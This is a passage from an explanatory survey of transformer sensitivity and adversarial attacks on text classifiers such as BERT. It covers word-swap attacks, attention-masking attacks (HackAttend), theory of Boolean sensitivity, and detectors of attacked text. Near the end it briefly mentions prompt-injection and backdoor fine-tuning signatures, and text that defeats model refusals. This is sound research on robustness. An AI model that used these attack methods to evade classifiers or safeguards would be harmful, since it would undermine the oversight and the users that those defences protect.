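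In the attack, Varre and colleagues took two inputs with different labels, found the token in each that received the most attention from CLS, and swapped the two tokens. They then checked whether each prediction changed to the other input's label. For models with several heads, they repeated this for every head and reported the highest success rate. They tested softmax and five alternatives, with and without forcing the alternatives' weights to a fixed total, and presented the success rates in charts.

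The softmax model with one layer and one head was easy to attack. Its query always comes from the same CLS token and its inputs carry no position information, so each vocabulary token has a fixed score and the model closely resembles Vσ(a). The attack replaces one input's highest-scoring token with the other's, which is likely to get a lot of weight too. If all value vectors favour their labels equally strongly, the prediction flips once the new token has more than half the weight. With even attention over ten tokens, the new token would have only 10%.

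The new token is conclusive evidence for a different label, so it isn't a synonym of the one it replaces. The altered input is also unlike anything in training, where all the tokens in an input agree, so training never required the model to weigh one token against nine others. The test therefore shows that the model relies too much on one token, but it doesn't produce an adversarial example in the usual sense, which would preserve the input's meaning.

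The attack's success rate fell as Varre and colleagues added heads and layers. Each head still concentrated its attention, but different heads focused on different tokens, so replacing one token left the evidence from the others intact. The decline is more convincing because extra heads also gave the attack more tokens to try. The largest models in this test had only two layers with four heads each, compared with 12 layers with 12 heads each in the standard version of BERT.

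Larger models could still have a token on which many heads depend. The attack considered only each head's top token, while a search such as TextFooler's tries many words and measures their effect on the whole model. For deep models, the experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that one concentrated head can be a weak point if it attends to a meaningful word and the prediction relies on that head. A head can have a high top weight without meeting either condition.

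## Why trained transformers ignore most single-token changes

If a prediction relies on only a few tokens, changing any of the others should have little effect. In trained transformers, changing one random token rarely changes the prediction, and several theorems help explain why. Much of this work uses strings of bits instead of text, because we can then count exactly how many single-bit changes alter a function's output.

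### Counting the changes that matter

The average sensitivity of a Boolean function is the number of single-bit reversals that change its output, averaged over all inputs. Its maximum sensitivity is the largest such number at any one input. Three example functions of 101 bits are parity, a copy of the first bit, and majority, which indicates whether ones outnumber zeros.

For majority, reversing one bit changes the result only when the vote is 51 to 50 and the bit is on the winning side. About 16% of strings have this split, each with a sensitivity of 51, and the rest have a sensitivity of zero, so the average is 8.0. For n bits, majority's average sensitivity grows in proportion to √n.

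| Function of 101 bits | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Random reversals that change the output | Strings where some reversal changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 | 101 | 100% | 100% |
| Majority | 8.0 | 51 | 8% | 16% |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1% | 100% |

Copying the first bit has the lowest average and the lowest maximum sensitivity, but an attacker who can choose which bit to flip always succeeds against it. Majority is eight times as sensitive on average, yet the same attacker fails on 84% of strings. Maximum sensitivity counts how many single changes would alter the output at the most fragile input. It differs from worst-case sensitivity because an attacker needs only one change that alters the output for the given input.

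### A limit that shrinks with length

In a transformer, one symbol's influence on the output can shrink as the input gets longer. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that changing any one of n symbols except the last changes the output at the last position by O(1/n), or at most a constant divided by n.

The proof assumes that the parameters stay fixed as n grows and that the steps between attention layers can amplify a change only by a limited factor. All attention scores then lie between −A and A for some number A. Even a token with the highest possible score, competing against n − 1 tokens with the lowest, has a weight of only

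exp(A) / (exp(A) + (n − 1) exp(−A)) ≤ exp(2A) / (n − 1)

In the first layer, the changed symbol can therefore change the vectors at other positions by only O(1/n). In the next layer, each position averages one vector that changed a lot but has a weight of O(1/n), and n − 1 vectors that each changed by O(1/n). The average therefore also changes by O(1/n), with a larger constant, and the same argument applies to every later layer. The inequality in Hahn's proof covers only the content path. The same limit holds for the weight path, because the changed token's weight can rise or fall by at most exp(2A)/(n − 1), and the scores of the other tokens barely change.

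This makes parity difficult. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parity, but the model's outputs for them get closer together as the strings get longer. The model can still give the right answer the higher probability every time, but on long strings that probability is barely above one half. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a running state, avoids this problem because it can store the parity so far and reverse it at every 1.

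The limit depends heavily on A. If A is 1, no token in a text of 10,000 can have more than 0.07% of the weight. If A is 10, one token can have 99.998%, and the limit barely restricts attention until the text is hundreds of millions of tokens long. Hahn notes that the result is asymptotic and that, for any maximum length, some transformer computes parity perfectly. The theorem alone therefore can't explain why models ignore changes in texts of ordinary length. Nor is it specific to softmax, since a similar proof works for other fixed-depth networks that average many inputs smoothly, such as convolutions with average pooling.

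Hahn proved a stronger result for a simplified transformer in which each head attends only to the top-scoring token. In any long enough string, we can fix a tenth of the bits so that the output depends on only a limited number of the others, however long the string is. Most of the input then has no influence because the heads attend to the fixed bits instead, but this happens only when those bits have the chosen values.

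### Two escapes from the limit

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer by hand that computes parity correctly at any length. Its first layer attends evenly to all tokens, which gives the share of ones and hence their number, k. A feed-forward step marks position k, and two heads in the second layer test whether that position is odd or even. For an even number n of tokens, the final logit is

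± 2 tanh(c) / n²

where c is a positive constant and the sign gives the answer. With c = 1 and 100 tokens, the logit is ±0.00015, so the model gives the correct answer a probability of 50.004%.

Layer normalization can remove this lack of confidence. It divides a vector by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0, a vector whose only nonzero entries are s and −s comes out the same size however small s is, and the model can be as confident as we like. In practice ε is positive. Chiang and Cholak used 10⁻⁵ in training, and at that value the division can enlarge a vector by a factor of at most 316. Hahn's limit then applies again, but with a much larger constant, because every normalization step can contribute such a factor.

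The other escape is to multiply the attention scores by log n. Suppose a head must copy the first bit, and the first position scores 1 while the others score 0. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the first position gets only 0.27% of the weight. After multiplication by log n, its exponential is n instead of e, and its weight is

n / (n + n − 1)

which is always more than one half. A trained model can get the same result at a limited length by learning larger query and key matrices, but the weight falls again on longer inputs. When Chiang and Cholak trained ordinary transformers to copy the first bit of 10-bit strings, accuracy on 1,000-bit strings was hardly better than guessing. With the scaled scores, it was perfect.

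Scaling also helped with English-to-Vietnamese translation when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and translated longer ones. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 11.4 to 12.4. Scaling did not change the score significantly when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths. In both tasks, scaling helps because it makes the output more sensitive to a token that matters.

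Neither workaround made parity learnable. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers of the same size as their hand-built one, using many different settings, but none learned parity. When they varied the single parameter that computes the share of ones, the loss oscillated so rapidly around the correct value that gradient descent would struggle to find that value.

### Why training favours insensitive functions

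Transformers tend towards low sensitivity even before training. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) gave random weights to transformers and LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, and measured how often flipping a random input bit changed the output. When they drew the weights uniformly from −10 to 10, nearly all transformers had very low sensitivity, while LSTMs were often much more sensitive. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, both had low sensitivity, but the transformers' was still lower.

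They also tested whether random networks computed the parity of five input bits. About 1 in 30,000 small LSTMs did, but none of 10 million transformers did. If all functions of five bits were equally likely, the chance of a network computing parity would be less than 1 in 2 billion.

The difference persisted after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave 1,000 random 40-bit strings random labels and trained transformers and LSTMs on them until they made no errors. Because the labels were random, the data did not determine how the networks should treat other strings. The trained transformers were much less sensitive than the LSTMs.

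This preference helps or hurts depending on the task. LSTMs easily learned to compute the parity of all 40 bits, but transformers could not. When only four of the 40 bits mattered, transformers learned the rule even if 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs memorized the training data and did no better than chance on new strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the transformers' success.

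Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty with sensitive functions by a cost that falls on the parameters. For a function with average sensitivity asₙ at length n, they proved that

C × (average squared blow-up) ≥ asₙ / √(n log n) − H/n

The blow-up measures how much the layer normalizations can together enlarge a change, C grows with the size of the weight matrices, and H is the number of heads. The first term on the right is 4.7 for parity of 100 bits and 12 for parity of 1,000, so computing parity on longer inputs requires larger weights or more extreme normalization. For copying the first bit, the term shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer.

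A model that depends on extreme normalization is fragile, because a slight change to its parameters alters the enlargement. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a tiny random change to the parameters. For a model with outputs of −1 and 1, sharpness on long inputs is at least about asₙ/n if the network is wide. For parity, asₙ/n is 1, which is also the error of a model that always answers 0, halfway between the two labels. For majority and the first bit, asₙ/n goes to zero. Parameter settings that compute parity are therefore isolated points, and a model moved slightly away from one no longer computes parity on long inputs.

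Experiments with 4 to 30 bits matched this. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority and the first bit, and hardly rose with length. As transformers learned parity of 25 bits, their loss dropped suddenly just as sharpness shot up. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the truth table of random 10-bit functions. The models filled in the rest with functions that were less sensitive than the true ones and had less sharp solutions.

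The theorem applies to transformers that see the whole input at once and answer in a single step. If a model writes down the parity after each bit, each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays low. With these intermediate results written out, sharpness remained low even at lengths of around 300. But flipping any input bit still changes the final answer, so a model that writes out intermediate steps can be very sensitive as a whole even if each step has low sensitivity.

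### Disturbing one token with random noise

Reversing a bit has no exact equivalent for words or images. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, instead add Gaussian noise to the embedding of one token, or to one patch of an image, and check whether the predicted label changes. They repeat this for every position. For inputs X of T tokens, the sensitivity is

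S = (1/T) × average over X of (number of positions where the noise changes the label)

It equals the probability that noise at a random position of a random input changes the prediction.

One study compared an LSTM with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on two tasks in which the model decides whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. Both networks had the same number of layers and were trained from scratch. The study also tested a version of RoBERTa that used ReLU instead of softmax in its attention layers. ReLU keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, and the resulting weights don't have to add up to 1.

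| Dataset | LSTM | RoBERTa with softmax | RoBERTa with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (news sentences) | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| QQP (questions from Quora) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The noise vector was nearly four times as long as the embedding, because the noise had a variance of 15 in each entry and layer normalization had given the embedding's entries a variance of about 1. Disturbing one token this much still changed RoBERTa's prediction on MRPC only once in 500 attempts. LSTMs reacted most to tokens near the end of the input, while RoBERTa's sensitivity was fairly even across the input apart from a peak at the CLS token.

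The advantage over LSTMs does not appear on every dataset. When Bhattamishra and colleagues tried similar noise and random word replacements on two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB, the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs.

Softmax does not seem necessary for low sensitivity, since the ReLU version was even less sensitive. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that softmax may raise sensitivity by concentrating attention on fewer tokens. Their theoretical argument for a low-sensitivity bias also omits softmax. It uses linear attention, which takes the scores themselves as weights, and an approximation of how very wide networks train. Under these conditions, a network generally learns functions faster when they combine fewer bits, though the proof compares even and odd numbers of bits separately.

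### Many weak clues or one strong clue

A model that uses only a few tokens isn't always more sensitive than one that uses many. Vasudeva and colleagues separated sensitivity from the number of tokens used in an artificial task with two labels. Each label had one special token and a larger set of common tokens. Each input contained copies of the correct label's special token and a mixture of common tokens, most of them from the correct label. A model could find the right answer from either the special token or the majority of the common tokens.

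For this test, the researchers replaced tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of adding noise. In one version, each input had three copies of the special token, while the common tokens favoured the correct label by only three to two. Replacing one special token leaves two others, so a model that relies on them has a sensitivity of 0. A model that counts common tokens has a sensitivity of 0.29, because changing one of them can overturn the narrow majority. In the other version, each input had only one special token, and the common tokens favoured the correct label by 12 to 5. A model that relies on the special token then has a sensitivity of 0.03, and one that counts common tokens has a sensitivity of 0.

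One experiment tested which clue a one-layer softmax model had learned by replacing all the special tokens in the test inputs with those of the opposite label. Accuracy fell to 0 in the version with three special tokens and stayed high in the version with one. In both versions, the model had learned the less sensitive rule, whether that rule used one kind of token or many.

The fall to 0 also shows that low single-token sensitivity doesn't guarantee robustness to larger changes. No single replacement could change the model's label, but replacing three tokens reversed every prediction. The altered inputs contained conflicting clues, so the replacements didn't preserve meaning, but an attacker working with real text can also change several words.

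### What the robustness results cover

Vasudeva and colleagues link low sensitivity to robustness with a theorem about random noise. Suppose each bit of an input keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise becomes a random bit. If a function has maximum sensitivity m, the probability that its output changes is at most

½ (1 − ρ^(m²))

For ρ = 0.9, this limit is 5% when m is 1, 17% when m is 2 and 46% when m is 5, so the guarantee weakens quickly as m grows. It also requires a low maximum sensitivity, whereas the experiments measure average sensitivity. The function that copies the first bit has m = 1 and reaches the 5% limit exactly, but an attacker can change its output every time by flipping that bit.

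The experimental evidence for robustness comes from images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, two vision transformers had sensitivities of 0.005 and 0.001, compared with 0.08 and 0.37 for two convolutional networks with similar training accuracy. Another network, ConvMixer, also splits images into patches but has no attention. Its sensitivity was 0.08, so splitting images into patches doesn't explain the transformers' low values.

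The transformers were also more accurate on almost all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, which adds blur, noise, simulated weather and digital distortion to the same test images. To test whether sensitivity itself affects this accuracy, Vasudeva and colleagues trained one vision transformer with a penalty on the squared change in its output caused by noise in one random patch. They trained another on additional noisy images with the correct labels. Both methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on various corruptions, most clearly on noise and blur.

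The penalty experiment is better evidence than the comparison between architectures because the network stays the same. But the gain was largest on corruptions that resemble the training noise, and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C were not chosen to defeat a particular model. So the experiment doesn't establish that the penalty would protect a text classifier from someone searching for synonyms that cause it to make mistakes.

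### Disturbing every token at once

Average sensitivity considers one change at a time. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, propose replacing it with noise stability, which measures how well an output survives noise on all inputs together. For a function f and a random input X,

Stab(f) = average of f(X) f(Y), where Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z

Here Z is independent noise and ρ sets how closely the noisy input Y follows X. For functions of bits, the equivalent noise replaces some bits at random. The parity of k bits has a stability of ρᵏ. When ρ = 0.9, this is 0.9 for one bit and 0.12 for 20 bits. Every function of bits is a weighted sum of such parities, so a function with high stability consists mainly of parities of a few bits.

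The method gives a simple description of a randomly initialized attention layer. If the token vectors are very long lists of numbers, each position attends to one randomly chosen token, and the stability of the output is proportional to

ρ × s(ρ)

where s(ρ) is the probability that the position still attends to the same token after the noise. The factor ρ reflects noise in the content, and s(ρ) reflects shifts in the attention weights. If attention moves to a different token, the old and new outputs are unrelated. Training changes the query and key matrices, so this formula doesn't carry over directly to trained models.

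Haris and colleagues also measured each token's influence in 256-token texts by how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in that token's embedding. In GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa, 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half. The first and last tokens had the most. However, every token had some influence, and a measure based on small changes can miss the effect of replacing one word with another, which changes the embedding by a large amount.

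A training term that rewards noise stability made a small transformer learn modular addition in about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500. On Wikipedia text, a model trained with this term reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps. These gains are in training speed and don't show that the models resist attacks better.

### When low sensitivity is a mistake

A classifier that always gives the same answer has a sensitivity of zero, so low sensitivity is useful only if the task calls for it. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, show how noisy training data can lead a transformer to learn a function that is too simple. They computed each label from a clean string of bits, randomly flipped some bits, and trained the model on the noisy string with the original label. They then tested the model on clean strings.

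Suppose the correct label is 1 when three bits are all 1 and 0 otherwise, and noise flips each bit with a probability of 25%. When all three noisy bits are 1, the chance that all three original bits were 1 is 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction from noisy data is therefore always 0, even though that is wrong for one in eight clean strings. The correct function has an average sensitivity of 0.75, while the best predictor for the noisy data has a sensitivity of zero.

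Peters and colleagues proved that, for random functions of many bits, noise lowers the sensitivity of the best predictor on average. Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the correct function is also the best predictor for noisy inputs. Transformers learned sparse versions of both from noisy data. On 3,200 random functions of a few bits, they usually failed to learn the correct function, even though they were nearly as accurate as possible on noisy validation data.

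That failure could come simply from minimizing the training loss. To isolate the effect of the low-sensitivity bias, the researchers chose a target function that predicted the noisy labels only slightly better than a much less sensitive function did. Transformers learned the less sensitive function. When the researchers penalized low sensitivity, some transformers learned the target function, but only if the penalty had about the right strength. LSTMs also failed to learn it, because they memorized the training data.

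The experiments reversed bits independently, often at high rates, and natural text may behave differently. But the experiments show that a model can ignore a change because it has learned the wrong rule. For example, a classifier that ignores the single token "not" in a review may have low sensitivity and still be wrong.

### How an attacker gets past a low average

RoBERTa's average sensitivity of 0.002 on MRPC is compatible with almost any attack success rate. Suppose an attacker can replace each word of a 20-word review with any of 50 candidates, and an average of two of these 1,000 edits (0.2%) change the classifier's label. If every review has two such edits, an attacker who tries all the candidates always succeeds. If the successful edits all belong to a few reviews in which every edit works, the attacker succeeds on only 0.2% of reviews.

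A well-chosen word can also change a label that heavy random noise does not, because random changes mostly miss the directions to which a network is most sensitive. Conversely, a model that reacts to heavy noise may be stable under every real synonym. Testing with random noise therefore cannot replace a search over permitted edits.

When a model ignores most tokens, an attacker's search can even become easier. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that the label in sentiment analysis often depends on a small subset of the words, so an accurate classifier should ignore most random edits and react to a few. TextFooler's deletion step takes only about 256 queries to find these words in a 256-word text, and the attacker can then concentrate on them.

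## Testing whether attention is the weak point in text classifiers

TextFooler finds the words that decide a prediction by deleting each word in turn and rerunning the model. Attention weights might give an attacker the same information in a single run. If they did, and if changing the weights alone could reverse a prediction, attention would be a strong candidate for the weak point of a text classifier. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on BERT.

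### Replacing the most-attended word

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) ran an early direct test in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*. They attacked three classifiers of Yelp reviews: an LSTM with an attention layer on top, BERT, and a three-layer version of BERT without pretraining. Each attack replaced one word, and the attacks differed mainly in how they chose which word to replace.

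For the attention attacks, Hsieh and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all 12 heads in BERT's first layer. They picked the word with the highest or lowest average and replaced it with random vocabulary words until the label changed. For the greedy attack, they replaced each word in turn with a vector of zeros, picked the position where the output probability changed most, and tried vocabulary words there. Both types of attack search for replacements in the same way, so the gap between their success rates measures how well attention weights indicate the vulnerable position.

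The researchers repeated the attacks on MultiNLI, an entailment task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They left out the version of BERT without pretraining because its accuracy was too low. The table gives success rates on 100 texts per task that all the models had classified correctly.

| Word replaced | Yelp: LSTM | Yelp: BERT | Yelp: BERT, no pretraining | MultiNLI: LSTM | MultiNLI: BERT |
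|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, one try | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1% | 17.8% | 9.2% |
| Any word, listed synonyms only | 27% | 6% | 15% | 63% | 56% |
| Least-attended word | 16% | 11% | 32% | 57% | 53% |
| Most-attended word | 62% | 17% | 35% | 78% | 54% |
| Word found by greedy search | 79% | 52% | 53% | 95% | 75% |

Replacing the word with the most attention worked on the LSTM for most of the reviews that greedy search could break. For BERT, replacing the word with the most first-layer attention worked on only 17% of reviews, compared with 52% for greedy search. Replacing the word with the least attention worked on 11%, and with 100 reviews the 6-point gap could easily be chance. On MultiNLI the gap was one point. First-layer attention is therefore a poor guide to BERT's vulnerable words. Last-layer attention was no better, with a success rate below 10% on Yelp.

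The two kinds of network use attention differently, which probably explains much of this contrast. The LSTM has one attention layer, which averages the word vectors into the single vector that the classifier uses, so a word with a weight of 50% supplies half of that vector. In BERT, 11 more layers follow the first, and part of each word's vector bypasses attention, so a low first-layer weight does not mean that a word has little influence on the answer.

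The first row shows average sensitivity. By that measure, BERT and the LSTM were almost equally stable on Yelp, and they differed clearly only when an attacker searched for a damaging word.

### Why BERT was harder to fool

*BAE* (2020), which introduced an attack that uses BERT to propose replacement words, also found BERT more robust than an LSTM. It tentatively attributes this to BERT's size and its pretraining on a large corpus. The version of BERT without pretraining allows a partial check. Greedy search fooled this version as often as it fooled the full BERT, and much less often than the LSTM, so pretraining doesn't explain BERT's advantage over the LSTM there. Pretraining did seem to help against the synonym list, which fooled the full BERT in 6% of cases and the version without pretraining in 15%.

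Hsieh and colleagues conclude that models built on self-attention are consistently more robust than recurrent ones. But in their own results, replacing the least-attended word fooled a non-pretrained BERT twice as often as it fooled the LSTM. The models also differ in many ways besides self-attention, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

Many of the altered reviews may not have been valid adversarial examples. In a second version of the greedy attack, Hsieh and colleagues chose replacements that moved the model's sentence embedding as little as possible. This version succeeded on 78% of reviews against the LSTM and 50% against BERT. Human raters chose the original label for only 52.1% of the texts that fooled the LSTM, which is close to chance, and 68.8% of those that fooled BERT.

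Multiplying each success rate by the share of matching human labels gives about 41% for the LSTM and 34% for BERT, and narrows the gap from 28 points to about 6. The correction is rough because raters sometimes mislabel unaltered reviews too, and Hsieh and colleagues report no ratings of the originals. Still, much of the LSTM's apparent weakness may come from edits that obscured the reviewer's opinion.

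Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, studied four methods of attacking BERT by substituting words. From human ratings of individual substitutions and a probabilistic analysis, they concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks failed to preserve meaning.

### Translation

Transformers also did better in translation. In one test, Hsieh and colleagues changed up to three words of an English sentence to force a chosen word into the German output. This worked on 27.5% of sentences for an LSTM and 10.5% for a transformer. For example, changing "in this vein" to "as this vein" made the transformer produce the target word "Art", German for "kind" or "manner".

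In the other test, they put one common typo into each sentence. The LSTM's BLEU score fell 46%, from 25.10 to 13.44, while the transformer's fell 25%, from 34.90 to 26.02. They trained the LSTM themselves but used a public pre-trained transformer, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

### A reversed label with nearly the same attention

One pair of examples shows what happened to the attention weights during a successful attack. Both models classed the original review, "I truly enjoyed my visit here", as positive.

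The attack on the LSTM replaced "my" with "cello", and the prediction became negative. About a third of the total attention weight moved, with the weight on "enjoyed" dropping from 0.528 to 0.309 and the weight on "visit" rising from 0.090 to 0.267.

Against BERT, the attack replaced "enjoyed" with "jammed", and the prediction again became negative. The weight on the replaced word rose only from 0.126 to 0.133, and no other word's weight changed by more than 0.010. About 2% of the weight moved in total.

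We can compare the two paths by treating BERT's weights as if they came from a single head. The content path is then 0.133 times the distance between the value vectors of "enjoyed" and "jammed". The weight path is at most about 0.017 times the largest distance between any two of the old value vectors. If those distances are similar, the content path is about eight times as large as the weight path.

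The example is imperfect evidence. An average over heads can hide large shifts, because a rise in one head can cancel a fall in another. The weights in other layers may also have changed more. "Jammed" is not a close synonym of "enjoyed", so some difference in how the model treats the two sentences is justified.

### The theoretical argument and its assumptions

Hsieh and colleagues explain BERT's stability by how few attention scores one changed word can affect. Suppose the vector of word j changes by Δ. For any other word i, only one score in its row changes, and it changes by

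xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Δ

where xᵢ is the vector of word i, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. This is the dot product of xᵢ with a fixed vector. In a space with many dimensions, most vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so most of these dot products are small.

Their theorem assumes that the word vectors are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and that Δ has a length of at most δ. The average absolute change in the score is then at most

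‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ δ / √d

The √d appears because the squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so a typical entry is about 1/√d in size. With BERT's 768 dimensions and all the other factors equal to 1, the limit is 0.036.

Real word vectors are much longer, averaging 15.5 and 21.5 in two BERT models that Castin and colleagues measured. If the word vectors and the edit both have a length of 15.5, the limit grows by a factor of 240, to 8.7. Attention divides this by 8 before softmax, which leaves 1.1, enough to triple a token's exponential. The actual change may be much smaller, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is negligible.

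The assumption of uniformly spread vectors also leaves out the effects of training. Training makes the queries and keys of some words match closely, and an attacker can look for a replacement word that exploits those matches. The theorem bounds only the average change over random words. It does not cover value vectors or the changed word's own row, where a new query can alter every score.

In a simple recurrent network, a changed word alters every later state. Hsieh and colleagues found that in BERT the change stayed near the edited word after the first layer but spread to the whole text over later layers. Under the attack that limits embedding changes, the embeddings moved by 56% of their original length in BERT and by 83% in the LSTM.

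### Changing attention without changing the text

If the weight path is a weak point, altering the attention weights should be enough to change an answer without changing the words. Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this on BERT in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, using a method called HackAttend. Here, an attention entry is the attention from one token to another in one head, such as from "a" to "emotional".

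1. Switch off each layer's heads, and then each head separately, and rank them by how far the probability of the correct answer falls.
2. In the highest-ranked head, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry.
3. Mask the 1% of entries with the largest gradients. Masking removes a pair before softmax, so its weight becomes zero and the other tokens in the row take over its share.
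4. If the answer is still correct, go on to the next head, through all 144 if necessary.

Masking does not change the value vectors in that layer, so the disturbance starts only in the attention weights. In a sentiment example, HackAttend masked the attention entry for "a" and "emotional" in "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience", which changed the prediction from negative to positive.

Liong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three multiple-choice tasks and on the film reviews of SST-2. As a baseline, they also masked random entries in random heads. They calculated success rates using only texts that BERT had answered correctly.

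| Task | Accuracy before masking | Success of HackAttend | Success of random masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM (dialogue comprehension) | 64.7% | 98.9% | 61.7% |
| HellaSWAG (everyday reasoning) | 39.6% | 99.9% | 88.4% |
| ReClor (logical reasoning) | 51.8% | 100% | 77.9% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.9% | 27.4% | 0.6% |

HackAttend was effective because it chose entries by their gradients. When Liong and colleagues still chose entries this way but picked the layers and heads at random, success hardly changed on any task. When they ranked the heads but picked the entries at random, success was close to that of fully random masking.

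The random baseline looks surprisingly strong on the three multiple-choice tasks, partly because it also gets up to 144 tries per question. If the tries were independent, a success rate of less than 0.7% per try would be enough to reach the 61.7% on DREAM. Random masking can therefore have a high overall success rate even if nearly every random mask leaves the model's answer unchanged.

Low accuracy probably made these answers easier to reverse as well. HellaSWAG offers four options, so random picks would be right 25% of the time. If BERT's answers were a mix of reliable ones and random picks, an accuracy of 39.6% would mean that about half of its correct answers were right by chance. For those answers, the top option may score barely higher than the others, so almost any disturbance could change the order.

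Liong and colleagues also report masking an average of 9 entries per head on SST-2, but between 611 and 2,151 on the other tasks, which have longer texts. The highest count, for ReClor, is hard to reconcile with the stated 1%, because a ReClor text of average length has about 15,600 entries per head, 1% of which is 156.

The larger counts do not explain the gap between tasks, though. When Liong and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.01%, HackAttend succeeded 92.5% of the time on HellaSWAG while masking only about 12 entries per head, and 72.7% of the time on DREAM with about 6. On SST-2, it masked 9 entries and succeeded 27.4% of the time, so BERT's sentiment predictions depend much less on individual attention entries. Liong and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends mostly on local keywords, whereas comprehension requires connecting distant parts of a text.

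TextFooler's word swaps reversed about 87% of BERT's correct predictions on the same kind of text, short film reviews, although some of the swaps changed the meaning. TextFooler can also replace several words, which disturbs every attention head at once, so the two success rates aren't a fair comparison between changing attention and changing words. They do show that a classifier's predictions can survive most small changes to its attention weights and still be easy to change by swapping words.

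### Could a word swap produce the same masks?

A mask can remove one pair of tokens from one head without changing anything else, but a word swap can't be that selective. In the first layer, the score between two tokens depends only on those two tokens. To lower the score between "a" and "emotional", an attacker has to replace one of them, since replacing another word, such as "inconsistent", has no effect on it. But a word that replaces "emotional" has a new key, query and value vector, and the new key changes its score with every other token in all 12 heads.

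In later layers, a changed word can affect any score indirectly, but the attacker still controls only the words. A 15-token text has 225 entries per head, of which HackAttend would mask two. There are 25,200 ways to choose them, or about 3.6 million possible masks across 144 heads. With 50 candidate replacements per token, the same text has only 750 single-token edits, so most of the masks can't have a matching edit. A valid edit must also preserve the meaning.

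An edit could have a similar effect to a mask without reproducing it exactly, if it lowered the important scores and changed only others that don't matter to the prediction. Liong and colleagues did not search for such edits, and they present HackAttend as a way to study attention, not as a practical attack. They also propose a defence, S-Attend, which masks random attention entries during training.

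### Attention patterns as signs of an attack

Other studies look for traces of an attack in the model's internal calculations. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) built a detector that selects 20 words in a text, masks each in turn and measures how far the model's sentence embedding moves. A small recurrent network then classifies the text as altered or unaltered based on the pattern of movements. They compared several ways of selecting the words across three datasets, three attacks and two models.

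Selecting words by attention was hardly better than selecting them at random. In 17 of the 18 settings, the detector's accuracy differed by no more than about 3 percentage points between the two methods. The exception was a set of misspelled news articles, where attention raised accuracy from 78.2% to 90.2%. Selecting words by the gradient of the loss beat random selection in every setting, by 2 to 15 points. Gradients were also better at picking out the words that the attacker had changed.

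This agrees with the weak results of attention-based attacks on BERT. Attention may still matter, because the gradient of the loss captures every effect of a word on the output, including those that pass through the attention weights. An attention weight alone leaves out the value vector it multiplies and everything that happens in later layers.

Patterns across whole heads are more informative about attacks. In *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) gave each of BERT's 144 heads an adjustable gate. For each text, they froze the network and tuned the gates to find a small set of heads, usually 20 to 40, that could still produce BERT's original answer. A detector using only the gate values distinguished attacked texts from genuine ones with 66–83% accuracy, depending on the task. Adding features from later tests on the same heads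 raised accuracy to 73–92%.

However, when Biju and colleagues plotted the gate patterns, attacked texts clustered with genuine texts of the class that BERT had wrongly assigned to them. When an attack made BERT label a positive review as negative, BERT used much the same heads as it did for a genuinely negative review. The procedure encourages this result because it tunes the gates to support whatever answer BERT gave. The pattern may therefore reflect the wrong answer without having caused it.

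Topological studies describe the overall shape of a model's internal data, for example how points join into clusters as the threshold for linking them changes. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* applies this approach to six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. It reports that two attacks, hidden instructions in the input and fine-tuning that plants a backdoor, leave a consistent topological signature in the models' internal representations. Those representations reflect every component of the model, not only attention, and neither attack is a synonym swap.

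*Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (2026) treats attention maps as networks of linked tokens and uses them to predict whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. It does not study attacks. It compares its features with text length and simple attention statistics, and stresses that information useful for prediction may not faithfully explain what the model does. Interpretability research in 2025 found unusually dominant attention in text that defeats language models' refusals.

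An attention map may change only because the content passed between layers has changed. If a new word's value vector alters the first layer's output, the second layer computes different queries and keys from that output, and its attention weights change too. A detector that uses attention maps works equally well whether or not those weights contribute to the error, so its accuracy can't show whether attention is the weak point.

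### Removing a head after an attack

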